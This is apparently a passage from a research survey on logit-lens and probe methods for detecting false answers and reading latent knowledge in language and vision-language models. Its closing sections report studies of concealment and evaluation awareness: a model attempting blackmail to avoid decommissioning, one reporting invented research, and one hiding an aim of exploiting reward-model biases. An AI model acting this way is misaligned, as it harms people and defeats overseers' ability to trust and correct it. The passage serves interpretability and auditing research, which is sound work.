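The labels raise the same question as those of Jiang and colleagues. When asked who directed *The Beekeeper*, one model wrote "a man who has been in the film industry for a long time", and the detector flagged every token as false, although the answer is unhelpful, not false. A detector can score well on such data by distinguishing names from filler, and no independent test seems to have established how much Factoscope relies on this.

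### When the question is whether a text is true

In all of these experiments the model supplied a fact, but a model can also judge someone else's claim. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles from three collections were real or fake. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers varied which letter meant "real". They used the logit lens to read the answer and its probability at every layer.

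Accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, even though random guessing between the two options would give 50%. It was this low because the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter, so there was no answer to score. This leaves open whether the middle layers had already distinguished real articles from fake ones in some other form.

Once the letters appeared, the models first became too confident and then partly corrected this in the final layers. Singh and colleagues measured the correction by calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 0.3. On one collection, LLaMA-3-8B ended with an accuracy of 87% and a calibration error of 0.016. On a harder one, the three models ended with calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.29.

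The researchers then used versions of the articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in different styles without changing whether they were true. Across all combinations of model and collection, neutral and objective rewrites changed the calibration error by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40.

A stronger attack made fake articles read like CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones like tabloids. In the most damaging version, accuracy fell to between 31% and 41%, well below chance, while the models' confidence stayed high. On the collection where LLaMA-3-8B had been right 87% of the time, its accuracy fell to 37%. Across all the attacks on that collection, confidence in the upper layers stayed near 0.95. The models seem to have relied partly on style, which the attack had reversed.

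The confidence trajectory did not reveal these errors. The late correction that worked on the original articles failed on the rewritten ones. But it is unclear whether this failure is specific to judging truth, because nobody tested the models on another task with the rewritten articles, such as identifying their topics. A single model also produced all the rewrites, and its sensational style may be unusually uniform.

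### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that describe images sometimes mention things that aren't there. These errors are easier to study with the lens than most, because many objects have short, common names and annotators can check whether an object is in the picture.

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, measured how early a model commits to its final candidates. They took the set $S_K$ of the $K$ most likely tokens in the final output and added up the probability that layer $l$'s readout, $p_l$, gives them:

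$$M_K(l) = \sum_{v \in S_K} p_l(v)$$

Between about layers 20 and 30 in three models, this sum was higher for objects in the picture than for invented ones. The difference held for values of $K$ from 20 to 80. The measure needs no answer key, but it shows only how early the model settles on a set of candidates, which can include both real and invented objects.

Other methods look for the object in the hidden states for the image, which the model divides into patches, each with its own position in the input. Internal Confidence (2024) applies the logit lens to every patch and takes the highest probability it finds for the object's word. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. In the middle and late layers, the model attends to the image equally strongly for real and invented objects, but the regions with the most attention decode to the object's name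 only if the object is real. Some invented objects disappear when the researchers mask a confusing region of the image. Others persist because they often accompany something that is there.

The choice of position matters here too. In *Instruction Lens Score*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to the words of the instruction, such as "Please describe the image in detail", instead of the image patches. These words come after the image, so attention can combine evidence from all of its patches. In one picture without a bag, some patches decoded to "bag", but the instruction tokens gave the word little probability. Across the models they tested, reading at the instruction improved AUROC by at least 8%.

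Even so, finding a word in the image does little to verify an answer when the question is about more than whether something is present. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person in a green jacket. If the model answers that the person's hair is green, the lens still detects "green" in the image, so the answer passes the check. Both uses of "green" share one row of $W_U$, as do the two senses of "bug".

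Their alternative, ContextualLens, compares hidden states directly. It averages the middle-layer states of the answer's tokens and finds the image patch with the most similar state. The state for "green" in this answer also carries information about hair, so it matches the jacket less well. The results below are for Qwen2-VL-7B, with 250 test questions of each type. The score is average precision, and the score expected from guessing differs by question type.

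| What the question is about | Guessing | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute, often colour | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| A comparison of two objects | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| A spatial relation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| The environment | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| An action | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Text in the image | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
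| A count | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The lens was close to chance on questions about attributes, comparisons and relations, and worse than chance on questions about the environment. It did somewhat better on actions and written text, and Phukan and colleagues attribute its remaining weakness there to answers that take several tokens. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which can be read without access to hidden states, beat the lens on every type of question. On a second model, the lens beat this probability only on actions and comparisons, and only slightly.

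The researchers used labelled questions to choose which layers ContextualLens compared, which gave it some advantage. On the second model, though, choosing the layers from other types of question made little difference, except for questions about written text. ContextualLens failed mainly at counting, because a patch showing a car doesn't resemble the word "two", however many cars there are.

### How much comes from word position

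In October 2026, a robustness test showed that a much simpler detector could match most of these methods. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, used only how late an object's name appeared in the caption. Invented objects tend to come later, perhaps because models describe large and obvious things first and then add things that usually accompany them. These are the average AUROCs for six models on captions of 5,000 images:

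| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention to the image | 0.81 |
| Position in the caption | 0.80 |
| Internal Confidence (logit lens) | 0.76 |
| ContextualLens | 0.73 |
| Output probability | 0.70 |

The logit lens and ContextualLens rank in the opposite order to what Phukan and colleagues found for attributes and relations. Context matters less when the only question is whether an object is present, although the ranking varied from model to model.

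Chen and colleagues then tested which detectors depend on where an object's name appears in the text. They removed the sentences before the name, or replaced them with uninformative text to keep the name in the same place. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% of the resulting change in the attention score and 20% of the change in the ContextualLens score. Internal Confidence didn't change, because it is computed only from the image patches.

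The researchers also kept the caption and replaced the image with a blank grey one. A detector that checks the caption against the image should then fail. Internal Confidence dropped to chance or below, but the attention detector did almost as well as before, so it can't have been relying much on the image. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier in the caption, and the attention detector fell close to chance, behind both Internal Confidence and ContextualLens.

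On ordinary captions, the lens-based detector was therefore weaker than word position, but it measured something more relevant. It also added information that the other signals lacked. Adding it to a combined detector that already used position, attention and hidden-state similarity raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.61 to 0.66 on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

If invented objects come later in captions, word position may partly explain the earlier commitment that Fazli and colleagues found for real objects. Comparing real and invented objects at the same positions would help to settle this.

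### One token for a whole answer

Most of these uses of the lens require someone to specify which token to follow. Yu and colleagues had to know the right answer before they could look up its rank, so their method can be used to study errors but not to detect them on questions that nobody has checked. The detectors from Jiang and colleagues and from He and colleagues follow the model's own output instead. They therefore have the same weakness as the produced token's cross-entropy, because a false answer that the model has learned thoroughly could emerge in the same way as a true one.

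These studies also usually track only the start of the answer, as the truth margin did. Yu and colleagues used the first token, as did Jiang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues scored objects with longer names the same way. Factoscope joins tokens into a complete first word, but it would still accept "Stanley Kramer", another director, as the answer to the question about *The Shining*.

In longer answers, the first token may carry no information about the fact. If the model writes "The film was directed by Stanley Kramer", the trajectory of "The" is irrelevant, and nothing is false even at "Stanley". The error is in "Kramer", so a detector would have to find that word before using its trajectory. Multiple-choice letters avoid this problem, but as the news experiment showed, the lens may reveal nothing useful until the letters appear in the upper layers.

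## Lens features compared with classifiers trained on hidden states

A clear lens signal is stronger evidence than a missing one. If the right answer ranks first in a middle layer's readout, the hidden state points along a direction that can change the output. An answer missing from the readout may still be in the hidden state in another form. Kongmanee also considers success with the lens more informative than success with a probe, because a probe can use so many coordinates that it often reaches high accuracy too easily.

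Studies disagree about whether classifiers detect false answers better from lens features or from whole hidden states. Hidden states seem to have the advantage, because researchers compute lens features from the hidden state, which therefore contains all the information in the features and more. Two recent studies found that lens statistics beat hidden states, and others found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers gave each classifier as input.

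### Where in the answer to look

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. They let four Mistral and Llama 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. Earlier detectors had mostly read the last token of the response, but Orgad and colleagues found more information at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They used a language model to locate these tokens. The AUROCs below are for TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions:

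| What the detector reads | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final logit in the whole response | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Lowest final logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Hidden state at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Hidden state at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Whether a probe beat the logits on Mistral depended on the probe's position. A probe at the end of the response did worse than the logits of the exact answer, but a probe at the exact answer did much better. Position mattered less on WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. The probes beat the logits at every position on that dataset, reaching 0.92 on Mistral against at most 0.59 for the logits.

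Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. The AUROCs mostly stayed above 0.5 but rarely exceeded those of the final logits alone on the new dataset. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse between datasets.

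The signal that carried over may have been mostly uncertainty, which the logits already show. In a related test, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes identified questions that got many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

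### Lens statistics against one hidden state

In a direct comparison from October 2025, the lens performed better. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) put 6,557 TriviaQA questions to six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged any answer that did not exactly match a reference. The researchers then trained random forests on 80% of the questions to predict which answers were right. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by comparing one input at a time with a threshold.

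One forest received seven lens statistics for every layer and position: the entropy, the rank and cross-entropy of the token the model produced, and four yes-or-no values. These recorded whether the produced token was in the smallest set of tokens holding 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability. The other forest received the raw hidden state at the first token of the answer, from the best-performing layer.

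| Model | AUROC, lens | AUROC, hidden state | Accuracy, lens | Accuracy, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.647 | 0.782 | 0.759 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.779 | 0.679 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.647 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.729 | 0.749 |

The lens features have a higher AUROC than the hidden-state classifier on all six models, but the hidden-state classifier is more accurate on three of them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the lens features have a higher AUROC on five models and are again more accurate on only three. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made almost no difference on the three Llama models, lowering the TriviaQA AUROC by at most 0.008.

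The hidden-state AUROCs look too low for their accuracies, even allowing for the fact that the two measures can disagree because accuracy depends on a single cut-off. On Qwen 2.5 7B, where right and wrong answers are roughly balanced, the hidden-state classifier correctly classifies 78.2% of answers. If its scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.86, but the reported figure is 0.774. For the lens features on the same model, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.83 from an accuracy of 75.1%, close to the reported 0.826. The hidden-state AUROCs may have been computed from the classifier's yes-or-no decisions instead of its graded scores, which would understate them, so the accuracies may be the safer guide.

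The lens features also cover every layer and position, while the hidden-state classifier uses one layer at one position. Using several layers evidently helps, because lens features from all the layers before the last gave a higher AUROC than features from the last layer alone on every model. The additional positions should matter less on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, but the lens features still had the higher AUROC there on most models.

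Random forests are also poorly suited to raw hidden-state coordinates because each tree tests one coordinate at a time. Suppose right and wrong answers differ by two standard deviations along a direction that draws equally on 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of the same size. A linear probe along that direction classifies 84% of answers correctly. On any single coordinate, the answers differ by only 1/32 of a standard deviation, so a threshold is right 50.6% of the time, and about 5,200 training examples are too few to distinguish such a coordinate from noise. A single entropy or rank, by contrast, can be useful by itself. Liu and colleagues chose random forests because they are easy to interpret and had worked well in earlier research, but the choice may have considerably reduced the accuracy of the classifiers trained on hidden states.

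The same study also tested a much smaller feature, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lens readouts before and after each feed-forward block. On TriviaQA, this feature had a higher AUROC than the hidden states on five of the six models (0.729 against 0.647 on Llama 3 8B). On MMLU, it was close to chance, at 0.54 to 0.56 on the five models tested.

### Three entropies per layer

TriLens, the detector that Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps even less information. At each layer, it applies the lens to the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream, and records only the entropy of each readout. This produces 84 numbers per answer for Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network uses these numbers to classify the answer.

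The researchers compared TriLens with SAPLMA, a method from 2023 that trains a neural network on hidden states from selected layers. They used four question-answering datasets, with about 10,000 examples from each, half of them false. Each cell gives the AUROC of TriLens first and that of SAPLMA second:

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.928 / 0.812 | 0.927 / 0.741 | 0.943 / 0.833 | 0.911 / 0.777 |
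| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.905 / 0.773 | 0.906 / 0.702 | 0.924 / 0.769 | 0.810 / 0.830 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.914 / 0.732 | 0.917 / 0.704 | 0.943 / 0.777 | 0.886 / 0.759 |

TriLens beats SAPLMA in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin, and loses narrowly with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Logistic regression on the same entropies also beats SAPLMA in those 11 cases, so TriLens's neural network doesn't explain the lead. The entropies of the residual stream alone, only 28 to 42 numbers, are also enough to beat SAPLMA in the same 11 cases.

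The size of the lead is less certain. In a separate set of controls, the same features and the same kind of network scored 0.838 for Llama-3-8B on HaluEval instead of 0.914, and most of the other scores were lower too. The features still scored higher than SAPLMA in the same 11 cases.

A more serious limit is that the models did not write the answers that TriLens evaluated. The researchers gave each model a question and a ready-made answer, then recorded the entropies as the model read them. A model reading a false answer it would never have produced may well be in a different state from one making its own mistake. A detector can exploit this difference without being able to catch the model's own errors. However, the model's surprise at false answers does not fully explain the results, because perplexity scored only 0.53 to 0.65 on HaluEval and SQuAD2.0.

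Some of the signal probably comes from the wording. Yang and colleagues looked for the single layer where the residual stream's entropy best separated true from false answers. On SQuAD2.0, it was layer 2 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, with an AUROC of 0.75, and layer 4 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.73. Lens readouts that early in a network have little to do with the eventual answer. SQuAD2.0 also contains questions that its passages don't answer, so a detector may do well by recognising those. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the best layer was always the last or close to it, which fits better with the idea that entropy reflects whether the model can recall or work out the answer.

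### When the questions change

TriLens also held up better on new datasets than SAPLMA, the hidden-state classifier. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, TriLens had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.678 for SAPLMA. Training and testing on the same dataset gave 0.907 and 0.778, so switching datasets lowered AUROC by 0.059 for TriLens and 0.100 for SAPLMA.

The transfer result fits the earlier argument that a compressed feature can generalise better when it leaves out irrelevant coordinates, and the results of Orgad and colleagues, whose probes rarely transferred better than the final logits did. High entropy means much the same thing on any dataset, whereas a direction in the hidden state that separates true from false answers about films may not do so for arithmetic. But all four TriLens datasets consist of short questions with supplied answers, so the transfer result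 doesn't show that the entropies would work on long answers or on the model's own errors.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, on three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They wrote multiple-choice questions about facts in that data. SAPLMA scored between 83 and 86 out of 100 on questions drawn from web text, but between 28 and 60 on questions about events after the models' release.

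The two sets differed in difficulty as well as in exposure during training. Ye and colleagues had removed every newer question that any of the models could answer in open-ended form, to keep out facts the models might have picked up anyway, so the remaining questions were unusually hard. Measures based on the output also became less useful on them. The comparison shows that a good score on familiar facts may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show that lens features would have done better.

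### Directions that barely affect the vocabulary

One of the best results for hidden states comes from the part that the lens is least able to show. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, take the singular value decomposition of $W_U$ and keep only the directions with the smallest singular values, about 5% of the total. If $V_R$ is the matrix whose columns are these directions, and $h_L^{(i)}$ is the final hidden state at token $i$ of the answer, their detector computes

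$$\text{score} = \max_i\, g\big(V_R^\top h_L^{(i)}\big)$$

where $g$ is a small neural network that they train to recognise false answers. The maximum allows one bad token to condemn the whole answer. In an example where a model names Shanghai as the capital of the United States, the token "Shanghai" gets a score of 0.73. In the toy model, HARP would keep only the third coordinate, which holds the truth mark that the token list fails to show.

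On TriviaQA, HARP reached an AUROC of 0.928 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.929 with Llama-3.1-8B, where the best of six other methods scored 0.853 and 0.763. To check that the choice of directions matters, Hu and colleagues replaced them with the same number of raw coordinates, or of directions picked at random from the full decomposition:

| Input to the detector | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, NQ Open | Llama, TruthfulQA |
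|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.735 |
| Randomly chosen directions | 0.676 | 0.686 | 0.595 | 0.758 |
| Weakest directions | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

This comparison is well matched, and it suggests that the weakly amplified directions hold an unusual amount of information about correctness. However, it doesn't include the whole hidden state. The closest test to that varied the number of directions from 32 to 1,024. Detection was best with 256 directions and got worse with more, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

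HARP is therefore evidence for compression as much as for using hidden states. It discards about 95% of the coordinates, as a lens-based detector discards most of the readout, but it keeps the weak directions that the lens display hides. Hu and colleagues call these directions a "reasoning subspace", but that name goes beyond the evidence, since researchers have found other roles for them, such as maintaining attention sinks.

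The test questions may also have made the task easier. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and counted the question as known if at least one was right. They trained on three quarters of the known questions and tested on the remaining quarter plus all the unknown ones. The model's answers to unknown questions are nearly always wrong, so a detector can improve its results a lot by identifying questions the model can't answer. That is easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

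HARP scored 0.928 and TriLens 0.810 on the same model and dataset, but their tests differ too much for the scores to be compared. Perplexity, which involves no training, scored 0.831 on Qwen2.5-7B and TriviaQA in HARP's experiments and 0.704 in those of Yang and colleagues. The choice of answers and labels alone can evidently shift a score by more than the difference between the two detectors.

### Probes and truth margins on images

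The widest gap in favour of hidden states comes from models that answer questions about pictures. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, Mann and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the answer was right and compared them with the truth margin:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
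| Truth margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Hidden states, last five layers | 0.957 | 0.752 | 0.970 |

The truth margin is a single number, but it uses the answer key, so at the last layer it should separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly. An AUROC of about 0.7 suggests that the margins came from earlier layers, or that the token chosen to represent the right answer was often not the one the model used. Either would lower the lens's score for reasons largely unrelated to how much information it keeps.

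The probe scores are based on few wrong answers. The probe's 0.971 for Qwen2-VL depends on roughly 25, because only 200 of the 1,000 questions were held out for testing and the model answered 87.4% of POPE correctly. Across three models and four datasets, the probes beat the probability of the answer in only seven of twelve comparisons. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, PaliGemma's probe scored 0.795 and its answer probability scored 0.892.

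Using five layers instead of one barely helped these probes. If the same held for the text models in *LLM Microscope*, giving the hidden-state classifier more layers would not have closed much of the gap, and using a random forest would probably have hurt its performance more than using too few layers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Mann and colleagues also trained a sparse probe, which has to set most of its weights to zero. On layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5, it kept only 5% to 6% of the 4,096 coordinates. They don't report a separate AUROC for it, so it is unclear how much detection suffered. To test whether the model uses the selected coordinates, they removed the top five, and LLaVA's accuracy on 200 questions fell by two percentage points, or four questions. Removing five at random changed nothing. PaliGemma lost only one point when they removed 1,000 random coordinates, about half of the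 total. Monitoring a small set of coordinates may therefore be reasonable in one model but not in another.

### Sparse autoencoder features and lies

The most carefully matched comparison concerns lies rather than mistakes, and it doesn't involve a lens. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026) ran hidden states from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B through a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. It then trained the same kinds of probe on the hidden states and on the autoencoder's features, using 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The first two columns of results are for logistic regression. The last two are for probes that were trained on half of the test dataset itself and read the state after a follow-up question about whether the response had been deceptive.

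| Kind of lie | Hidden state | Sparse features | Hidden state, trained on this kind | Sparse features, trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

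The two representations perform almost equally, with hidden states slightly ahead on average. Changing the dataset affects performance far more. On lies about hazardous knowledge, both probes score below 0.5, so they tend to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.13 on these lies at the deeper of two layers. Reversing its output would give 0.87, but knowing to do that would require labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

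Lens statistics compress the hidden state, whereas sparse autoencoder features far outnumber its coordinates. Although most of these features are zero at any one time, a probe trained on 1,000 examples can still overfit them. The result is therefore evidence that rewriting the hidden state in sparser terms doesn't by itself help detect lies, but it doesn't show whether reducing the state to a hundred well-chosen numbers would help.

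### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments compares lens features with hidden states on equal terms. An equal comparison would require computing the lens features from exactly the hidden states that the other classifier receives, at the same layers and positions. If the lens features cover 32 layers, the other classifier should see all 32 states, perhaps after standard dimensionality reduction. The exact answer tokens would be a sensible position, since they made a large difference to the probes of Orgad and colleagues.

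Both classifiers would also have to use the same data, preferably answers that the model itself produced, including wrong answers to questions it sometimes gets right. The number of labelled examples should vary. If lens features do better with 500 examples but worse with 50,000, their advantage is that they are easier to learn from. If they still do better with 50,000, the classifier trained on hidden states is probably badly suited to its input.

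A fair comparison needs the same classifier for lens features and hidden states, but that is not enough, as the random forests in *LLM Microscope* show. It would be better to train a linear probe, a random forest and a small neural network on each representation, choose the best on separate validation questions, and report the results for all three. *What do your logits know?* used linear probes on both hidden states and logits, but to recover the contents of images rather than to detect false answers. Controls with the same number of features, like HARP's random directions, would show whether lens features help because of what they measure or because there are few of them.

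Each detector would then undergo the same change of dataset, with no retraining and no new choice of layer or cut-off. Reporting errors that the model repeats consistently as a separate group would be useful, since a detector that relies on uncertainty will probably miss them.

The researcher could also train a classifier on the lens features and the hidden states together. If adding the hidden states improves detection on the original dataset but not on a new one, the added information is probably specific to the training questions. An improvement on both would mean that the hidden states contain information about correctness that is absent from the lens features and carries over to new questions.

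## Reading what a model holds but does not say

A detector's score can indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but not what answer the model held instead. Sometimes the right answer is visible in an earlier layer, as in some of the failures that Jiang and colleagues studied. Researchers have since looked for similar gaps between a model's internal state and its output when it miscounts letters, withholds a secret word as it has learned to do, or represents its input as a possible test without saying so. How much these cases reveal about belief depends on which of the four senses of the word the evidence supports.

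### Letters that a model can't count

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models were right not much more than a third of the time. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the base Llama models gave each of the three answers almost equally often.

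The researchers then trained linear probes to read the count of each letter from the hidden state at the end of the word. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. At most layers the probes were more than 80% accurate, and they could read the count whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information evidently didn't reach that point.

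Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that a model had got wrong, to see what happened to the right answer. At each layer, they subtracted the right number's probability from that of the number the model eventually gave. This gap widened sharply at the end of the network. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that a few late blocks suppress the right answer.

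The gap is a poor measure of suppression, though. The researchers kept only wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the last layer. It can also widen while the right answer gains probability. If "1" rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and the correct "2" from 0.08 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20 although nothing has pushed "2" down. Activation patching gave more direct evidence. Replacing the output of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B with its output from a run where the number was correct made the model favour that number less, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

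The model believes the wrong count in the thinnest sense of belief, the next token, but holds the right one in the second sense, information that an observer can decode. The evidence doesn't clearly establish belief in the third sense, because the patching replaced whole states or block outputs instead of the encoded count alone. Saying that the model computed the answer and then overrode it may also overstate the evidence. A linear probe could work out the count from a hidden state that records how a word is spelled, even if the model never counted anything.

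If the count can be read from the hidden state whether the model answers correctly or not, finding it there doesn't show that the model is about to make a mistake. An error detector would have to compare the probe's count with the model's answer, which would require a probe trained on labelled examples of every letter.

### A word the model must not say

Nobody had trained those models to hide the count. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, studied deliberate concealment by training 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play the game Taboo. Each model gave hints about its own secret word, a single-token common noun, without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. If a lens finds the word, the model therefore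 can't have copied it from the text.

Their lens procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model for a hint and record the hidden states of its reply.
2. Apply the logit lens at layer 32 to every position in the reply.
3. Average each token's probability over the positions.
4. Discard every token that the model actually wrote, since the secret can't be among them.
5. Take the top token, or the top five, as guesses.

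The researchers repeated this with ten requests per model. They compared it with a sparse autoencoder, taking the features that were most active on average and looking up the word that each one stood for. They also tried several methods that need only the model's text:

| Method | Models whose secret came out in at least one of ten attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
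| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the reply with words like "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

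The 75% for the lens overstates its performance because five guesses from each of ten replies can produce up to 50 candidates, while the prompting methods got one guess per attempt. With one guess, the lens did no better than the autoencoder by the first measure and only slightly better by the second. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secret often appeared there, but someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know that in advance.

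A token readout suits a single-word secret unusually well. The word has its own row in $W_U$, so a single score can represent it completely. Every hint depends on the same word, so averaging over the reply strengthens the signal, and an investigator can recognise a correct guess at once. A secret such as "recommend the sponsor's product to anyone who seems rich" has no row, and its parts ("sponsor", "product", "rich") could appear in an innocent conversation about advertising. Cywiński and colleagues likewise suspect that the lens had an advantage because the secrets were single tokens, and that autoencoders might adapt better to more complex ones.

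With the lens, an observer can decode the secret from the hidden state. The best evidence that the model uses the secret is that another model could guess the word from the hints in 19 of 20 cases. The hints also stayed on the same word across different requests, which is some evidence of a stable disposition. But this evidence comes from the model's behaviour, and the researchers didn't alter the direction that the lens reads to see whether the hints changed.

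### Unspoken suspicions in Claude models

The researchers knew what they were looking for in the Taboo models, but auditors don't know this in a real audit. The J-lens, which reads a model's internal state by its average effect on later output, can suggest where to look. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several such audits.

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission the model that day. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model was reading about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" at the decommissioning notice. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognized that the scenario was not real.

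To test whether this recognition affected what the model did, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark", across the layers with readable output. The share of replies whose written reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 replies to 13. In most of the remaining replies, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test.

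This would be evidence of belief in the third sense, information that the model's later computation uses. But Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that removing these directions may only stop the model from writing words like "test". Once the model writes that it is in a test, that sentence influences everything it writes afterwards, so blocking the words could change its behaviour even if its unwritten assessment stayed the same. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model didn't attempt blackmail even in the unaltered replies that never mentioned a test. A comparison with 28 unrelated directions would help to rule out general disruption, but wouldn't answer Nanda's objection. Forbidding the words in the output without changing the hidden states could test it.

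Another case involved a suspected prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and an auditing program returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results and reported invented research progress instead. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" at positions inside the search results. This explains the puzzling reply, but the researchers report no intervention on these tokens, so the evidence supports only the second sense of belief.

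The same is true of a model with a concealed aim. Like the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier, it had learned to exploit the biases of reward models without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues read its state at the start of its replies to ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 tokens. They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the model with it. But the researchers already knew to look for these words, which appeared among unremarkable ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Nanda found the result impressive but warned that training a model on a narrow subject may make it represent that subject all the time. If so, the words would show what the model was trained on, but not necessarily what it was trying to do.

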